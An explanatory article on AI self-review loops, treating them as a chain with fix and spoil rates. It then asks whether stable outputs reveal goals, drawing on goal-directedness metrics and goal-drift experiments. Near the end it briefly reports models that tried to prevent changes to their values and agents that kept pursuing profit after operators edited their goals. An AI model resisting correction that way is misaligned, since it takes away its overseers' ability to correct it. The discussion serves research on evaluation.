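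Individual answers keep changing even when accuracy is at its limit. In the first loop, 5% of the right answers become wrong at each step and 20% of the wrong ones become right, so 8% of all answers flip while accuracy stays at 80%. In the second loop, 12% flip.

The chain also gives the probability that an answer is right if it has not flipped. One argument for trusting the town's library plan was that it had survived many rounds of revision. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers. In the first loop, a right answer has a 60% chance of surviving ten reviews and a wrong one has an 11% chance, so an answer that survives all ten is right 89% of the time. In the second loop, right answers survive 20% of the time and wrong ones 35%, so a surviving answer is right only 46% of the time, less often than an unreviewed answer. On such questions, survival makes an answer more likely to be right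 only if f is larger than s.

A single review raises average accuracy only if accuracy was below f / (f + s) beforehand, where f is the share of wrong answers the review fixes and s is the share of right answers it spoils. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, calls this the break-even rule. A very accurate model can therefore lose accuracy from a review even if f is much larger than s.

### Measured rates

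*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured both rates for 11 models by asking each question again after the model had answered it. Its "confidence level" is 1 − s and its "critique score" is f. The table gives some of the results on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, and the limit each pair of rates implies.

| Model | First answer | After one review | f | s | Limit |
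|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 61.2% | 60.9% | 5.6% | 4.1% | 58% |
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 84.0% | 33.8% | 4.4% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7% | 95.9% | 7.5% | 0.1% | 99% |

Accuracy rises toward 88% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and falls toward 88% for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo changed a smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but it started with more right answers and had few wrong ones to fix. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect, which matters most for reasoning models that already answer most questions correctly. At 95% accuracy, changing 1% of the right answers to wrong ones cancels out fixing 19% of the wrong answers.

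High accuracy also makes f hard to measure. Suppose a model answers 190 of 200 questions correctly (95%), then on review spoils four of those answers and fixes three of the ten wrong ones. The estimate of f is 30%, but with only ten cases the true value could be between 7% and 65%. The limit could then be between 76% and 97%, so 200 questions are too few to tell whether more reviews would help.

Telling a model to look for errors can make its settled answers less accurate. When Yang and colleagues did this with Llama3-8B on GSM8k, the chance of correcting a wrong answer (f) rose only from 44.9% to 47.9%, while the chance of changing a correct answer to a wrong one (s) rose from 8.3% to 22.3%. With these rates, the calculated limit that accuracy approaches over repeated rounds falls from 84% to 68%, which is below the accuracy of the model's first answers. The calculated limit is also below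 the starting accuracy on the two other tests in their comparison. A prompt that encouraged confidence reduced both f and s.

In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, five models without extended reasoning made 342 answers worse and 233 better when they reviewed their work. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had identified a problem that did not exist. The net loss was 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, possibly because the models had more right answers to lose on the easy ones.

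### Predicting where a loop will end

In a follow-up, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, used the rates from a single round to predict accuracy after t rounds:

Accₜ = Upp − αᵗ (Upp − Acc₀)

Upp is f / (f + s) and α is 1 − f − s, so this is the same chain in different notation. The predicted curves looked close to the measured ones over five rounds. The researchers also set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, and the loops ended at the same accuracy each time. When they added "Are you sure?" to the prompt, Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8k fell toward a limit below its starting point.

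The formula shows that a given model and prompt have an accuracy limit, but a model that is better at judging its answers has a higher one. It therefore doesn't support the paper's general conclusion that the theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", meaning review without outside feedback. The paper draws that conclusion because the measured limits were not very high.

The formula's prediction can also be wrong when the rates vary between questions. Suppose the model starts with 80% right on the easy half of the questions, and each review fixes 40% of the wrong answers there and spoils none of the right ones. On the hard half it starts with 40% right, and each review spoils 20% of the right answers and fixes none of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy is 60% before and after the first review, but it then drifts down to 50%, because the model ends up right on all the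 easy questions and wrong on all the hard ones. The formula predicts that accuracy will stay at 60%, because it uses the average rates from the first review, which are 10% for f and 6.7% for s. Yang and colleagues found that the average rates of Llama3-8B stayed nearly constant from round to round, but an operator with a different model or set of questions should check whether theirs do.

Other researchers use the same two quantities under other names. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) describes independent work by Liu and Meng, who use an "error correction rate" and an "error introduction rate" in a two-state chain and include commercial models in their experiments. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) measures "recovery" and "regression" as shares of all questions. By that definition, a model with 60% accuracy that fixes 20% of its wrong answers has a recovery rate of 8%, so published rates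 are not always comparable.

#### Eighty rounds on hard problems

*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applied the chain to single problems, using a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. At each step, the model checked its solution, wrote a short report, then wrote a new solution. Every prompt included the original problem, and no outside information entered the loop.

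Average accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.3% on the 2024 problems and from 74.4% to 83.4% on the 2025 ones. The researchers also tested nine problems that the model could not solve by a majority vote over 128 separate attempts. They did 64 parallel runs of up to 80 rounds each, and a vote over the last ten rounds gave the correct answer to five of the nine.

On a problem about a hexagon, 18% of single attempts were correct, compared with 80% of the loops' final answers. On a problem about lines crossing a disk, the share rose only from 7.5% to 20%, but the correct answer still won the vote because the wrong answers differed from one another. Most of the final answers were wrong on three of the five problems that the loops "solved", so an operator who ran a single loop on one of those three and trusted its last answer would probably have been misled. On the other four problems, at most about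 6% of the final answers were correct.

According to the paper's abstract, the outputs converge to a correct solution whenever improvement is slightly more likely than degradation. But in the chain, if f is larger than s, it follows only that more than half of the answers will be right in the long run, which may still be a decline. With f at 0.15 and s at 0.10, the limit is 60%, so the loop would lower the accuracy of a model that starts at 75%.

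Liu and colleagues also tried a loop that stops when the model approves its solution five times in a row or rejects it ten times in a row. It solved only two of the nine problems, because it often gave up too early and sometimes accepted a wrong solution. Repeated approval is weak evidence if the model is overconfident. A model that approves a wrong solution 90% of the time will do so five times in a row 59% of the time, even if its judgements are independent. They are probably not independent, since the same misunderstanding can affect all five. Stronger models can do better with this kind of loop. In a study the paper cites, several of them used it to solve five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

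### From Self-Refine to twelve-turn loops

Early results on self-correction seemed to conflict. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) reports that Self-Refine, the 2023 method of drafting, criticising and revising, produced gains of 5 to 40 percentage points across a range of tasks. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) found, in Lee's summary, that models often fail to correct themselves without external feedback. Both results are possible if f and s vary with the task and the prompt, and a gain on one kind of task does not guarantee a gain on another.

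Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, gave models a general instruction at every round to make their responses more moral, and performance converged. They explain that the repeated instruction activates moral concepts in the model, which makes the model less uncertain, and that performance levels off as these concepts stabilise. They regard convergence as desirable, and it does make a system more predictable, but the level at which performance settles matters more. A loop whose performance falls from 60% to 40% and stays there has also converged, and the paraphrasing models of Wang and colleagues also became less uncertain while they lost part of the original meaning.

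Javaji and colleagues ran longer loops, of 12 turns each, with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, code and advanced mathematics. After the first turn, the prompt contained only the model's last output and an instruction such as "make it better", without the original task.

The results for ideas depended on the instruction. When Javaji and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude for more novelty, an idea about sensors that follow ocean currents became a proposal for quantum-entangled organisms by the third turn. By the twelfth, it described the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. Another model raised the idea's originality score from 6 to 9 out of 10 and lowered its feasibility score from 5 to 1. When they asked Claude to make ideas practical, its feasibility scores became nearly perfect.

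On coding tasks, the best models passed the most tests on their first attempt, up to 90% for Claude, but their pass rates often fell to near zero by the fourth turn. The code also grew, reaching more than 40 times its original length for Claude under vague instructions. The memory rule probably caused some of the failures. The tests still checked the original task, but the model could no longer see it and couldn't know which function names or outputs the tests expected. The experiment therefore shows the danger of dropping the task from the prompt more clearly than it shows a weakness in reviewing code.

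In mathematics, Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2% and Llama's from 6.9% to 40.5%. Telling the models to explain each step in more detail worked best, and at the last turn Llama reached 82% and Claude 76%. These figures need an independent check. It would be surprising if a model as small as Llama had overtaken Claude on very hard problems, and by the last turn only about 1% of the phrases in Llama's detailed explanations were new. The grader was another language model, which received the correct answer and all 12 attempts together, so grading errors could have affected a whole run.

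One of Claude's runs settled on a wrong answer. The problem asked for the minimum value of n, which was 14. Claude began with 15, changed to 14 at the third turn and kept it until the sixth, then returned to 15 and defended it for the last six turns. Someone who checked only whether the final outputs agreed would have accepted 15.

### Reasoning models asked to think again

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, seem better at catching their own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measures a "blind spot", the tendency of models to overlook an error in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed much of the difference between them and other models. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 4.5% to 79%, compared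 with 89% with reasoning on. The model evidently had most of the ability it needed but did not start checking by itself.

*RiddleBench* (2025) reports that QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, judged its own flawed reasoning correctly 17.3% of the time, compared with 44.1% for another model's. The paper attributes the gap to the model's bias toward confirming its own work. But QwQ 32B had failed to solve the riddles behind its own flawed reasoning, and it may have been able to solve some of the riddles the other model got wrong. A fair comparison would use flawed reasoning from both models on the same riddles.

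Both tests contain only faulty reasoning, so they measure something close to f and leave out s. A reviewer that rejected everything would score perfectly on *RiddleBench*'s task but would be useless in a loop, because it would also reject correct answers.

Lee measured how often small models fix wrong answers and spoil right ones by telling them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" whether or not they were right. With its reasoning mode off and replies limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B fixed 12% of its wrong answers and spoiled 8% of its right ones. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it fixed 43% and spoiled 14%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. It must have worked out some of those corrections, because the questions had four options, and always replacing a wrong answer with a random alternative would fix only a third of the errors.

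The most stable answers in Lee's experiments came from OLMo-2 7B, which never changed an answer, right or wrong, when it had to respond to the challenge immediately. This stability came from having no chance to reconsider. With room for a full reply, the model changed 20% of its right answers to wrong ones and 34% of its wrong answers to right ones.

Lee also tried altering models' internal activations to stop them from giving up right answers. In Qwen3-4B, the strongest setting reduced the share of right answers that the model changed to wrong ones from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy stayed the same. An operator who values stability for its own sake could mistake the more stable answers for an improvement.

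More reasoning rounds help some newer models. In *Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose with the number of rounds, up to 12. The researchers measured this by cutting each record of reasoning short after every round and having the model answer from what remained. The rise may therefore partly show that models do badly when interrupted, rather than that they repair finished answers. On a coding test, extra rounds brought significant gains on the hard problems but not on another part. *InftyThink+* (2026), in which a summary links each round to the next, found the largest gains in the first few rounds. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy and let the model keep improving for longer.

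Reasoning ability does not always prevent a loop from making answers worse. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, became less accurate over repeated refinement, whereas a majority vote among independent attempts became more accurate as the number of attempts grew. The paper's proposed explanation is that an error in one draft makes similar errors more likely in the next. Ten rounds of review should therefore count as helpful only if they beat a majority vote among ten fresh answers, which takes about as much compute.

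### When another round helps

Revising answers can raise a model's accuracy without any outside information, as happened in the AIME loops and with Lee's challenge, which was the same for right and wrong answers. These results are stronger evidence than an informal study of repeated revision, after which one author suggested that errors stabilise, and only become tidier, until an outside check enters the loop. That suggestion does not hold in general, but it describes many individual errors well. In *MatSciBench*, 56% of the wrong answers that stayed wrong simply repeated the first answer.

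A closed loop can improve its answers because checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it. Few people can factor 2,021 in their heads, but most can multiply on paper to reject 41 × 49 and confirm 43 × 47. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats noticing an error, locating it and correcting it as separate abilities. It also proposes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to fix. If so, how well a model fixes weaker models' mistakes is a poor guide to how well it will fix its own.

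A simple formula shows how good the checking has to be. Suppose that each attempt is right with probability p, and that a reviewer accepts right answers with probability r and wrong ones with probability q. If the loop starts afresh after every rejection and stops at the first acceptance, its final answer is right with probability

p r / (p r + (1 − p) q)

Suppose a model answers correctly 30% of the time and repeats the task until a reviewer, which accepts 90% of right answers, accepts one. If the reviewer also accepts 90% of wrong answers, the final answer is right 30% of the time, the same as a single attempt, however many rounds the loop takes. If it accepts 30% of wrong answers, the final answer is right 56% of the time, and if it accepts 5%, the final answer is right 89% of the time. The reviewer can be the model itself or a set of software tests, and the improvement depends on how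 much more often it accepts right answers than wrong ones.

An outside check can also keep the model from spoiling right answers. If s is zero and f is not, the limit is 100%. Yang and colleagues confirmed this by using an answer key to stop each loop as soon as it produced the right answer, but someone who has the answer key doesn't need the loop. Formal verification, in which a program proves that code meets a written specification, is more practical. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) models a loop between a language model and a verifier as a chain that cannot leave the verified state once it gets there. The paper assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of what happened before. *Contextual Drag* gives reason to doubt this when old drafts stay in the prompt, and the chance may be practically zero when a problem is too hard for the model. Verification also cannot detect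 mistakes in the specification itself.

In *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (2026), models revised database queries more successfully when the feedback addressed particular parts of the query than when it was coarse. GPT-5's accuracy on one test rose from about 85% to 95% over three rounds and then levelled off. Smaller models also improved at first, but their accuracy fell noticeably from about the fifth round. Even a useful loop therefore needs a stopping rule, and the best number of rounds depends on the model.

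A check shows whether an answer works, while a search or measurement can give the model new facts. *TableSeek* (2026) tested a loop that looks for evidence in a large collection of tables. One model's score rose from 0.201 before refinement to 0.392 after seven rounds, which the paper attributes to new and usable information at each round. The rise alone doesn't establish this, because accuracy can also rise in a closed loop. Running the same number of rounds without new searches would show how much the evidence contributed. Ren and colleagues made a similar comparison by running their light puzzles with and without an outside check.

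The town loop has neither a test nor a source of new facts. Eight reviews may remove a contradiction from the library plan or make its wording clearer, because the model can judge those things from the text. But it cannot learn from the text that the roof is sound or that hardly anyone visits on Sundays. If the operator added a surveyor's report and the library's visitor figures to the prompt, there would be a reason to expect the next revision to be better than the first plan.

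## Whether a settled answer is evidence of a goal

Whether a settled answer is right doesn't show whether the model has a goal, since people pursue bad plans as persistently as good ones. A system with a goal should find another way to reach the same end when its usual means stops working or something blocks its route. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) similarly describes goal-directed agents as flexible systems that reach the goal from many starting points and can usually get round obstacles. Many settled loops reach the same answer from many starting points, but that isn't enough to show a goal, because a marble in a bowl also settles at the bottom wherever it starts.

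### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. He called this approach the intentional stance. We can predict a chess program more easily by assuming that it wants to win than by reading its code, and the assumption is useful whether or not the program has experiences.

Things without goals can pass a test based on prediction alone. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock does what something trying to stop the water would do, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They therefore define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects on the world.

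In one of their examples, a mouse stands on ice between two squares and chooses to go left or right. It slips the opposite way 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75% of the time, going right succeeds only 30% of the time and going left succeeds 70% of the time. A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse with a habit of going right behave identically on the original ice, but after the change, the first should start going left if it has learned about the ice, while the second will keep going right.

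By this definition a thermostat is not an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. Kenton and colleagues say that most systems trained by reinforcement learning are not agents either, because their behaviour is fixed after training. A language model's network is usually fixed too, but experimenters can tell the model in a prompt that an action now has a different effect and test whether it adapts.

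MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with some degree of competence, than by guessing at random. For a single choice among n options, the score is

score = E[ln p(choice)] − ln(1/n)

where p is the probability that the best-fitting goal-pursuing model gives to the choice, and E is the average over the system's actual choices. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, with two options, scores −0.50 + 0.69, or 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward it scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

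MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero on goal-directedness for any outcome it cannot affect. They also warn that we would learn little from scoring a language model on the text it outputs, because any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of acting that way. If we scored the town loop on how often it mentions a library, it would look perfectly goal-directed, as would a machine that can only print "library".

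A score of zero does not show that a goal is absent. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of the mouse in a grid with no cheese. A mouse that wants cheese then looks the same as one that doesn't, and zero is the only possible score. Shapiro's GPT-3 loops were similar because his program only saved RAVEN's outputs and fed them back, so RAVEN could not have helped anyone, whatever its goal was.

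Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how we can tell one goal from a slightly different one. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. The town loop might be aiming at a library, a place where children can read, or a plan that the operator will like. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score shows only how well a particular formal description fits the system. This is a good reason to specify the candidate goals before a test, but a weaker reason to give up testing, since an experimenter can often tell the goals apart by changing the situation, for example by offering the town a reading room in a school. Their objection is stronger for self-conversations, because a measure built for one agent treats everything else as its surroundings, while each copy in a self-conversation is responding to the other.

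The observer also may not know which goal to test. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes checking whether a system's behaviour is close to the best possible for many sparse goals, which reward only a few situations. Xu and Rivera have tried this only in toy environments.

### Similar outputs and similar means

Convergence in a loop is easy to confuse with instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will favour the same means. Steve Omohundro's 2008 work is the usual source. The standard examples of such means are acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. Money, for instance, is useful whether an agent wants to build a library or a swimming pool.

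If 20 town loops all end on a library, their outputs have converged, but this is not instrumental convergence. It would be closer to instrumental convergence if agents with different goals, such as building a library, a pool or a park, all began by raising money and stopped when they had enough. In Shapiro's tuned run with the goal of human freedom, RAVEN came to write about collecting data, which is useful for many purposes. But this was one run with one goal, and RAVEN only wrote about collecting data.

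Even when an agent acquires something, it can be hard to tell whether the thing is its goal or a means to another goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an end only through one means, it will appear at least as directed toward the means as toward the end. To tell the two apart, an observer has to create a situation in which the system can affect the end without the means.

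*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B in a grid maze. The model moved one square at a time, with the whole map in its prompt. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model picked it up in 17% of runs. It therefore treated the key mostly as a means, but not entirely, since 75% of its inefficient moves were toward the key. In another maze, with two equally short paths, it took the one with a useless key 67% of the time. The most likely explanation is a habit learned from text in which keys are usually worth collecting.

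### Three readings of one sentence

If the outputs keep stating a goal, the model may be repeating its prompt, defaulting to text it tends to produce whatever the prompt, or pursuing the goal. Only if it is pursuing the goal would the goal also guide choices unrelated to stating it. More than one of these explanations can be true. An agent told to maximise profits may both repeat the instruction and follow it, in which case it has the goal even though the goal came from the prompt.

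At step 20 of the tuned GPT-3 run without an objective, one of RAVEN's sentences begins "I want to make a difference in the world". *AGI Alignment Experiments* includes five outputs from this run, and all except the first contain the words "difference in the world".

The output that contains this sentence also repeats the fixed text's claim that RAVEN can do anything, so part of the output is clearly an echo. The phrase about making a difference is not in the fixed text, so an echo through the summaries can explain why the phrase lasted but not where it came from.

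A model default explains fairly well where the answer came from. RAVEN's prompt introduces a speaker with great abilities and no particular aims. Many personal statements and motivational texts have a similar speaker, and "make a difference" is a stock phrase in them. If this explanation is right, new runs should soon produce similar sentences even if the speaker has another name.

If RAVEN were pursuing the goal, we would expect its outputs to become more specific about who needs help, what RAVEN could do for them and what it has already tried. In the published outputs, RAVEN never names a person or a problem, and its only plan, to use its talents, is as vague at step 20 as at step 7. This doesn't rule out a goal, because the summaries may have removed some details and RAVEN had no tools. But an echo and a default together explain everything in the outputs, and assuming a goal doesn't help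 predict any of it.

### The case for reading more into stability

Later experiments better support the view that settled loops show goals. When models talked to themselves from the same prompts, different models settled on different subjects, and each reached its own subject from several openings. Claude Opus 4 also sometimes reached the "spiritual bliss" state in automated tests that had given it a task or role, so the tendency could override an instruction. If a colleague brought up the same subject in every conversation, even in meetings about something else, we would assume that they cared about it.

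But an accent would also meet all these conditions. It differs between speakers, is present whatever the topic, and shows up at work, yet most speakers are not trying to produce it. To tell a goal from such a habit, an auditor could keep steering Opus 4 back to its task. A habit of style should fade as the conversation gives it less to build on, whereas a model that was trying to reach the subject should look for new ways to bring it up, and should choose it over other rewards when it can.

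Another reply is that the goal belongs to a character in the text. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern every creature but have no goals of their own. On this view, the model simulates characters, and the characters have the goals. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds make a related argument in *Role play with large language models* (2023), using a game of twenty questions in which the model claims to have thought of an object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies. The model had not chosen an object and was playing the part of someone who had.

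The same method could test RAVEN's sentence. An experimenter could ask whom RAVEN intends to help and sample 50 answers from the same prompt. If the answers range from flood victims to chess players, the sentence wasn't based on any particular plan. The experimenter could also replace RAVEN in the prompt with a bored lighthouse keeper. A goal that belongs to RAVEN should then disappear, whereas a goal of the model's own should still affect what the lighthouse keeper does.

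The role-play view fits base models better than tuned ones. Tuning makes one character, the assistant, appear in almost every conversation, so the difference between the character's goals and the model's matters less in practice. Shanahan and colleagues warn that a model that only plays a character who wants to survive could still do real harm if it can act. The view is an account of who has the goal, and it gives little basis for predicting how effectively the system will pursue it.

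### Tests that use actions

Choices with consequences are better evidence than statements. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured whether eight models used their abilities fully in pursuit of a goal given in the prompt. Their score is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of random choices, and R_c is the result to expect if the model used all the ability it showed on separate parts of the task.

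In one task, the models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. With five blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the tallest pair 17.5. A model that could identify the tallest pair but built towers averaging 16.5 centimetres would score 0.6.

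Most models scored below 1. Every model measured each block fewer times as part of a larger task than when its only task was to estimate a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went on without doing so. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have given models competing aims, such as finishing quickly, so a low score shows that a model pursued the stated goal weakly, not that it lacks goals in general.

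In another test, a tower of 15 blocks fell partway through, and the models could rebuild it or give up. The collapse resembles the burned library in the town loop. Models that scored higher on the main tasks generally rebuilt more, except for the Gemini models. But rebuilding a tower involves repeating earlier actions, so a model that was just stuck in a pattern might do it too. Everitt and colleagues ran into this problem when they counted measurements as a sign of persistence, because some weaker models got stuck repeating the measurement command.

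A task with random errors is more informative. The models had to build two towers of similar height while the program replaced 20% of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted passages from Wikipedia. Repeating a pattern doesn't help, because the right correction depends on where the block ended up. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as their separate abilities predicted.

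Arghal and colleagues also changed the route to the goal by mirroring or rotating their mazes or swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance. They would have if the model had only a habit of moving in one direction. The researchers could also recover a rough map from the model's activations, including the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves mostly agreed with that map. Reading a model's outputs in a text loop cannot provide this kind of evidence.

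#### Keeping to a goal over many steps

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep to an assigned goal over a long run. Each of four models managed a simulated investment fund and was told either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. It then received news and emails that favoured the other goal. The main drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of the budget invested in line with the assigned goal. If an agent invests 80% that way without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

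After 30 steps, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a simple instruction to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with an instruction to minimise emissions. More forceful instructions, which told the agent to ignore everything else, nearly eliminated the drift.

But an agent can behave steadily under pressure by copying what it did before, much as a settled loop repeats its last output. If it bought profitable stocks last quarter, it can keep to its goal by buying them again. Arike and colleagues therefore told the agents to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to reducing emissions. After the switch, the right trades were the opposite of nearly all the agent's earlier ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, some with 64 steps before the switch, although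 in the hardest runs it was slightly slow to sell its old stocks.

To find out what caused the drift, the researchers replaced the agent's earlier activity with filler of the same length, and most drift scores fell considerably. When they replaced the agent's own past replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. This suggests that agents drift mainly because they copy the pattern of their earlier replies, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

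The agents' stated goals were somewhat informative in this study. When the researchers asked the agents at the end what goal they were following, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a wrong one, while GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, stated a wrong one in a large majority of runs. However, the agents could read their own trades in the prompt, so they may have been describing their past behaviour. A better test would be to ask each agent just before the switch and see whether its answer predicts its next trades.

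*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift in 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over a fund from GPT-4o mini, with 30 steps of GPT-4o mini's drifting trades in the prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but did not pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the right goal.

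Some of this drift depended on the wording of the instructions. GPT-5-mini drifted until the prompt said explicitly that the whole budget, including stocks already held, had to serve the goal. Drift also depended on the task. Most of the models recovered from GPT-4o mini's bad example when they had to rank patients in a simulated emergency room, possibly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund.

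Another of Menon and colleagues' tests helps distinguish an echo from a goal. A model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers edited its original instructions to say that its goal was to minimise emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, though the reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched. The two models that kept pursuing profit were more likely continuing whatever pattern their history contained, because they had no strong commitment to profit when they took over from GPT-4o mini. Someone who saw only the last ten steps might mistake their persistence for such a commitment.

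All these experiments on drift and block-building test goals that the experimenters assigned, so they show that models can pursue goals but not that models have goals of their own. Similarly, if a loop is stable because of its scaffold, that does not show that the model lacks goals in other settings. If the library disappears from the town's plans when the operator changes "better" to "different", we learn why that loop settled but not what the same model would do with tools and a long task. Arike and colleagues cite experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) in which models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values although no prompt had told them to, and evidence of that kind has to be assessed separately.

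### Observations that would separate the readings

Suppose the operator of the town loop adds a simulated budget and tools for hiring builders, renting rooms and ordering books, and the model still settles on a library. The operator could then make the following changes, one at a time.

| Change | Prompt echo | Model default | Pursuit of a library |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator removes all mention of libraries from the prompt | The library disappears | The library returns | The library returns, unless the prompt had supplied the goal |
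| The builders go on strike | The model places the same order again | The model places the same order again | The model rents a room or finds other builders |
| Orders to the builders now lead to demolition | The orders continue | The orders continue | The orders stop |
| The library opens | The model goes on proposing one | The model goes on proposing one | The model stops, or works to keep it open |
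| The council will cancel the library if a plan mentions it | Plans still mention it | Plans still mention it | Plans stop mentioning it, but the spending continues |

The last change is especially useful because talking about the library and getting it built now require opposite behaviour. A model that kept writing "library" would be very stable by any measure of its text, but it would defeat the goal an observer might attribute to it.

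The operator has to tell the model about each change, because even a determined agent can't adapt to a strike it doesn't know about. A model may also fail because it lacks the ability, which the operator can check by asking it directly to rent a room, as Everitt and colleagues did when they tested the parts of a task separately. Each change also needs a new run with a clean history. Otherwise the model may continue its earlier orders, as some did in Menon and colleagues' experiments.

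Even a model that gets around every obstacle may only be following the instruction to improve the plan. The operator can check by assigning a swimming pool instead of a library and creating the same obstacles. If the model works just as hard to build the pool, it is pursuing whatever goal the prompt contains. If it kept diverting the pool's money to a library, finding a new way each time the operator blocked the last one, a goal of its own would be the better explanation.
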